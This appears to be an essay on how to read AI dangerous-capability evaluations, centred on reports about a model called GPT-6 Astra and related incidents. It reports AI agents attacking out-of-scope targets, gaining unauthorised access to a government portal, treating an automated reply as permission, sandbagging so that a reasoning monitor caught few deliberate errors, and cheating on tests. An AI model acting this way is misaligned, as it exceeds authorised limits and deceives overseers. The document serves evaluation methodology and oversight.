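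The trial measured an average effect on beginners who had received four hours of training in using language models, so it does not refute the claim that a language model can give useful help with this work. A capability may exist even if most beginners fail to bring it out. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, though the models could have commented on a photograph of an experiment. A skilled user, a better interface or a newer model might have produced a different result. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

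The results do count against the common inference that a model that scores well on biology questions will turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. Models had outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory work, yet in the laboratory they often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A beginner may not notice such mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination are easier to learn by watching.

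How reassuring the trial is depends on how large an effect would matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends designing studies to detect the smallest increase that would be a safety concern, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. The interval in this trial excludes a fivefold increase in the average novice's chance of finishing, but not a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people tried. A trial with 77 people in the language-model group also could not reliably detect a large benefit for the one person in 100 who is unusually good at using these systems.

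The uplift ratio can mislead when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But if 1 per cent of people could succeed without help, there is a 47 per cent chance that nobody in a comparison group of 76 would. A single success in the group using the model would then make the ratio infinite by luck.

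### What incidents prove

Incidents show directly that a capability has become behaviour. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity the company detected in mid-September 2025. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

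If Anthropic's account is right, people have used Claude for real espionage. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the share of one campaign that Claude carried out, not a success rate or a measure of how often people try to misuse it in this way. To calculate how often they try, an analyst would need to know how many people tried, how many of them Anthropic noticed, and how much Claude was used in total. The case also has no comparison group, and a state-sponsored team might have attacked the same organisations without Claude, only more slowly or at greater cost.

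Collecting more cases doesn't show how often a capability becomes behaviour or harm. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, tags the 2025 report with one group label and Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse with 37. The increase could come from more misuse, more customers, better detection or a report with a wider scope.

The second incident began during a test. Diario TI reports in *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and said its models had taken actions that the company did not intend.

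The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua (2026), in *AI-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий портал Австралії та отримав доступ до закритих даних*, reports that OpenAI's models had contact with at least four Australian government sites and gained unauthorised access to one. Nobody was trying to make the model break in, so the incident shows that an OpenAI agent can get past a restriction while doing an ordinary research task. A red team's success under deliberate pressure would not have shown this. One site in four is not the rate of break-ins per task, because the models may have visited each site many times, and a rate would have to include similar tasks involving sites in other countries. The rate matters because one break-in in 200 tasks would call for very different precautions from one in two million.

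A lack of known incidents is also weak evidence, because somebody has to notice an incident and report it. Australia is investigating why its own systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI found the activity in an internal review in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Anyone outside OpenAI counting such incidents in July would have missed this one.

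## Published evaluation reports: what testers claim after a search

Most people learn about a search for dangerous capabilities only from a published report, and must infer from its wording what the search established. Reports on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 covered whether capabilities were present or absent and how often a behavior occurred. OpenAI announced that Astra could develop very serious cyberattacks, and reported biology scores well below the levels that would worry it most. The UK's AISI measured how often Astra attacked simulated targets that nobody had asked it to attack.

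### Astra and OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

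On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. No finite search can completely rule out a capability in any model, but OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High, so it evidently treats some results as weak enough to rule Critical out. In August, OpenAI declined to make the absence claim about Astra that it had made about earlier models, without claiming that Astra had the capability.

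OpenAI gave no scores, test names or numbers of attempts, so outsiders couldn't judge how close Astra was. But the wording suited the company's decision about how tightly to secure a model it was still developing. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Waiting for proof would have left the model under weaker controls in the meantime, while a false alarm would mainly have caused delay.

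On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed that Astra met it, which is an existence claim.

The best evidence for that claim comes from two searches described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and 12 hours later it worked on the public release. In the other search, Astra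 took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

If the experts had accepted the first browser attack, OpenAI would have reported that Astra defeated a hardened product when some of that product's defences were missing. After the recheck, the two searches show that Astra can defeat at least two hardened products. OpenAI withheld the products' names because people may still be using unpatched versions. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the result, but the products' maintainers have the details and could confirm them.

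However, two products are too few to count as "many". Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, used a wider range of targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. If those seven were a random sample of such challenges, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 35 per cent. OpenAI's finds are still valid, but given Irregular's failures, "many" is partly an extrapolation, and OpenAI's phrase "we believe" is appropriate.

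Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks Astra's memory of published flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have remembered them.

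A later AISI test supports the designation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in every run it completed, Astra took over a simulated company network that had no planted way in, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would do this, and that AISI describes the results as minimum capabilities. The simulation had no security staff, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

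### Astra's biology scores as evidence of absence

In biology, OpenAI's Critical level covers helping experts create a new pathogen. The company is preparing safeguards for future models that may reach this level, which implies that it thinks Astra has not. A claim that a model lacks a capability has to rest on searches that failed to find it, and OpenAI searches with harmless tests that stand in for the dangerous work. The table gives Astra's best result on four of these tests. On three of the four, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals.

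| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the results of a laboratory screen | Score of 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria and its host's genes will evolve | Error of 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |
| Picking the one protein in five that binds to a target (now retired) | 30% | 0% |
| Designing DNA sequences that beat those from a free tool (now retired) | 90% | 11.27% |

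Astra missed every threshold by a wide margin, but the thresholds are judgements. OpenAI based them partly on surveys of 14 or 20 outside experts and concedes that those for the two newer tests are difficult to set. No existing model is known to have the dangerous capability, so testers have no positive control for checking the thresholds, and building one would be reckless. They could instead give the same tasks and tools to human specialists. If people who could do the dangerous work also scored below 0.75, a model's failure to reach 0.75 would be poor evidence that it couldn't help them.

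Astra's score of zero gives little evidence of inability, because the test was faulty. Always picking one protein at random would be right about 20 per cent of the time, so Astra may have failed because of how it approached the question, perhaps by selecting several proteins or none. GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model in most respects, scored 7.6 per cent. OpenAI retired the test partly because some intermediate versions of Astra had worked out from a label in the test software that only one answer was correct.

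SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with OpenAI's filters off. Astra scored 57.8 per cent on one virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen on it, but its 61.6 per cent on another test was below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6 per cent. The helpful-only version rebuilt published biological AI models to 83 per cent of their original performance, compared with 69 per cent for its predecessor. Astra's biological abilities have therefore grown in some areas, but none of the evidence shows that it has reached the Critical level.

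OpenAI's own experiments on sandbagging also weaken any conclusion drawn from low scores. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a coding test, the monitor caught none. The drop on the multiple-choice test amounts to about 64 of the 400 questions, so the monitor might have flagged up to seven, which would be a useful warning if it almost never flagged honest answers.

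OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. Researchers told Astra to underperform in these experiments, so the results show that it can sandbag, not that it tends to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But using the helpful-only version only gets around refusals, and a model that sandbagged could still hide its knowledge of biology.

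OpenAI accurately says that Astra "scored below" each threshold, but those scores don't establish that Astra can't help an expert create a new pathogen. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how AI companies used to justify releases by arguing that their models couldn't do anything dangerous, and quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that such arguments would soon fail. OpenAI has given up that argument for Astra in cybersecurity, where it relies on safeguards instead, but still depends partly on it for the worst biological risks.

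### AISI's rate of unrequested attacks

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation and with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters meant to block dangerous activity) switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, one that reaches victims through software they rely on, against targets outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

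This is a frequency claim about AISI's scenarios, and each rate above zero is also an existence claim. The percentages would fit 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though other counts are possible. If those are the counts, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two models, but Astra's true rate in these scenarios could be between about 18 and 43 per cent. GPT-5.5's zero in 48 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6 per cent, so AISI's results would not show that it behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

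The rate also depends on how AISI designed the simulation. Astra often sent a request for permission before an attack. An automated reply left the decision to Astra, which sometimes treated that as approval. The older models never sent such requests, so a clear refusal might have lowered Astra's rate without changing theirs. A real user might refuse, or might not be there to answer. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say explicitly that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

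AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment was not real. Hiding such signs is hard. AISI says that in an earlier experiment, an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. AISI concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. That wording fits the evidence better than the Help Net Security headline, which doesn't mention that the attacks were simulated.

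In an earlier test, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 10 runs are about 8 per cent of the total, but this rate combines all the models and would have been lower if AISI had run Mythos 5 less often.

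### Two tests that rank the same models differently

OpenAI's tests of unrequested attacks ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite order. The company gave both models extremely hard cybersecurity tasks and placed tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack those targets instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that Astra was far more likely to stay within its authorised scope, and called it "our most aligned model to date".

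Both results can be right, because each is an average over a different set of scenarios. OpenAI modelled its test on a July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Astra could have learned to avoid that kind of misbehaviour but still be prone to another. In a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports OpenAI's claim for ordinary work at the company. None of these results justifies a general ranking of the two models.

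OpenAI partly acknowledged this before AISI published its results. On 9 September, six days after releasing the system card, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The first version lacks this warning, so anyone citing a system card should give the version's date.

### Missing counts and unequal comparisons

In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one measured outcome reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine gave the information needed to tell how far the trials depended on one another. Without exact counts, "no harmful responses observed" could mean none in 50 independent trials, which is compatible with a harm rate of up to 6 per cent, or none in 5,000, which lowers the limit to 0.06 per cent. Missing counts also make it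 harder to spot the "security theater" that Feffer and Sinha warned of in 2024.

Exact numbers can still mislead if the comparison is unfair. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, and that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. According to the system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attack programs wrote to break earlier models, so those models are expected to score lower. The same bias arises whenever testers save one model's successful attacks and run them on another. Half the prompts came from an attack program that had played no part in Astra's training. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the attacks, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

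OpenAI also ran a fairer test, in which the attack program adapts to each model's answers. OpenAI reports how the results change with the number of attempts, and counts a model as successful only if it resists all of them. Readers can then look up the result for the number of attempts a particular attacker could make.

Reported successes need checking too. AISI found models cheating in all its evaluations of cybersecurity capabilities. A model that gets the right result by exploiting a fault in the test has shown some skill, but perhaps not the one named in the report. For one of its benchmarks, OpenAI counts an attack only if a separate AI judge confirms that the attack used the intended flaw. Testers should state in their reports whether anyone made such a check.

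### Time and access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that red teams miss problems when they lack access or resources. Both were getting scarcer in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some outside testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Many shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and the connection limited how much they could use it.

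These limits can easily hide a capability. Astra took 41 hours to produce its attack on the public version of the browser. On AISI's simulated company network, Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A tester with five days and one connection could have finished only two runs of that length. Realistic tests are also expensive to build. The head of one testing company told Axios that a harder version of a popular benchmark would require buying information about unpublished flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

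The time needed to find a jailbreak can rise quickly from one generation of models to the next. In December 2025, the UK government reported that AISI's testers had taken minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation and several hours in the next (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of request. The testers still found some way to bypass every system they tested. A team limited to one hour would have found a jailbreak in the earlier generation and reported none in the later one. The time to the first success is therefore worth reporting, though it reflects the team's skill as well as the model's defences.

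The mix of skills in a team matters as much as time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, its team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got an attack that worked about half the time. If the team had included only conventional security experts, or had stopped earlier, it might have reported the flaws as harmless.

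### Independence from the developer

Apollo Research argues that developers should not know which methods red-teamers will use. Otherwise developers may, even unconsciously, train a model to pass the tests without fixing the underlying danger. Apollo adds that independent testing would bring in more people with different approaches. It also cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which investigators found that regulators had in effect left much of the safety assessment to the manufacturer. Apollo is an outside tester and would benefit from the policy it recommends, but its argument about training to the test doesn't depend on who makes it.

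A failed search is harder for readers to judge when testers keep their methods secret. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the type of search, its length and its success rate on controls, while keeping the prompts private.

Outside testers also depend on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access. In the Astra tests, SecureBio had a helpful-only version of the model and worked with OpenAI's filters off, which is much better access than many testers get. But OpenAI wrote the system card's summaries of SecureBio's and Irregular's findings, and readers need the testers' own reports to check whether those summaries leave anything out.

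Government testing in the United States is also voluntary. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for assessing whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, before those models become widely available. The government invites companies to take part but can't compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). If companies with worrying models decline, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

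Testing before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a capable model with harmful aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test. A search that finds nothing just before release gives no assurance about the months when the developer was already using the model.

### What a report of a failed search should state

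Kaur proposes a 22-item template for reporting a null result. Developers could fill in most of the items from data they already have. The table below keeps the items that matter most in a search for a capability. It adds safeguards, sandbagging, access and independence, which the reports on Astra and the complaints of outside testers show are important. The example in the table is invented.

| Item | Example |
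|---|---|
| The capability and the threat model | Taking over a small company's network unaided, for a criminal with $10,000 and a month |
| The model version and its safeguards | The release version, retrained not to refuse, with all filters off |
| The search method, tools and further training | Automated search with web access, two harnesses and training on 50 solved examples |
| The effort, and any limits on access | Three weeks and 2 billion tokens, with no usage cap |
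| What counts as one trial, and how many there were | One complete search, counted as one trial however many prompts it used |
| All outcomes, including partial and unfinished attempts | No success; the best attempt got through 9 of 20 steps; two attempts crashed |
| Results on positive controls | The same search succeeded on 18 of 20 models known to have the capability |
| Results on controls that sandbag | Ten of those 20 hid the capability, and the search succeeded on 8 of them |
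| Results on models known to lack the capability | No false finds in 20 models |
| Who ran the search, and who controlled publication | An outside company; the developer paid but could not block the report |
| The claim, with a date | "We found no sign of this capability under these conditions in March" |

Kaur also wants testers to register their harm categories and decision rules in advance, so they can't choose a convenient threshold after seeing the scores. If a harm may be too rare for any practical benchmark to detect, Kaur thinks the report should state this and name the other evidence the developer is relying on.

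Readers need the results on controls in the invented report to calculate how much the failed search should lower their estimate that the model has the capability. Suppose they put the chance at 30 per cent beforehand. The search found the capability in 18 of 20 controls, a detection power of 0.9, so its failure on the model lowers that chance to about 4 per cent. With only 20 controls, the power could be as low as 0.72 at 95 per cent confidence, which would leave a chance of about 11 per cent. Readers who believe that any model with this capability would hide it should use the 8 successes in 10 instead, which gives about 8 per cent.
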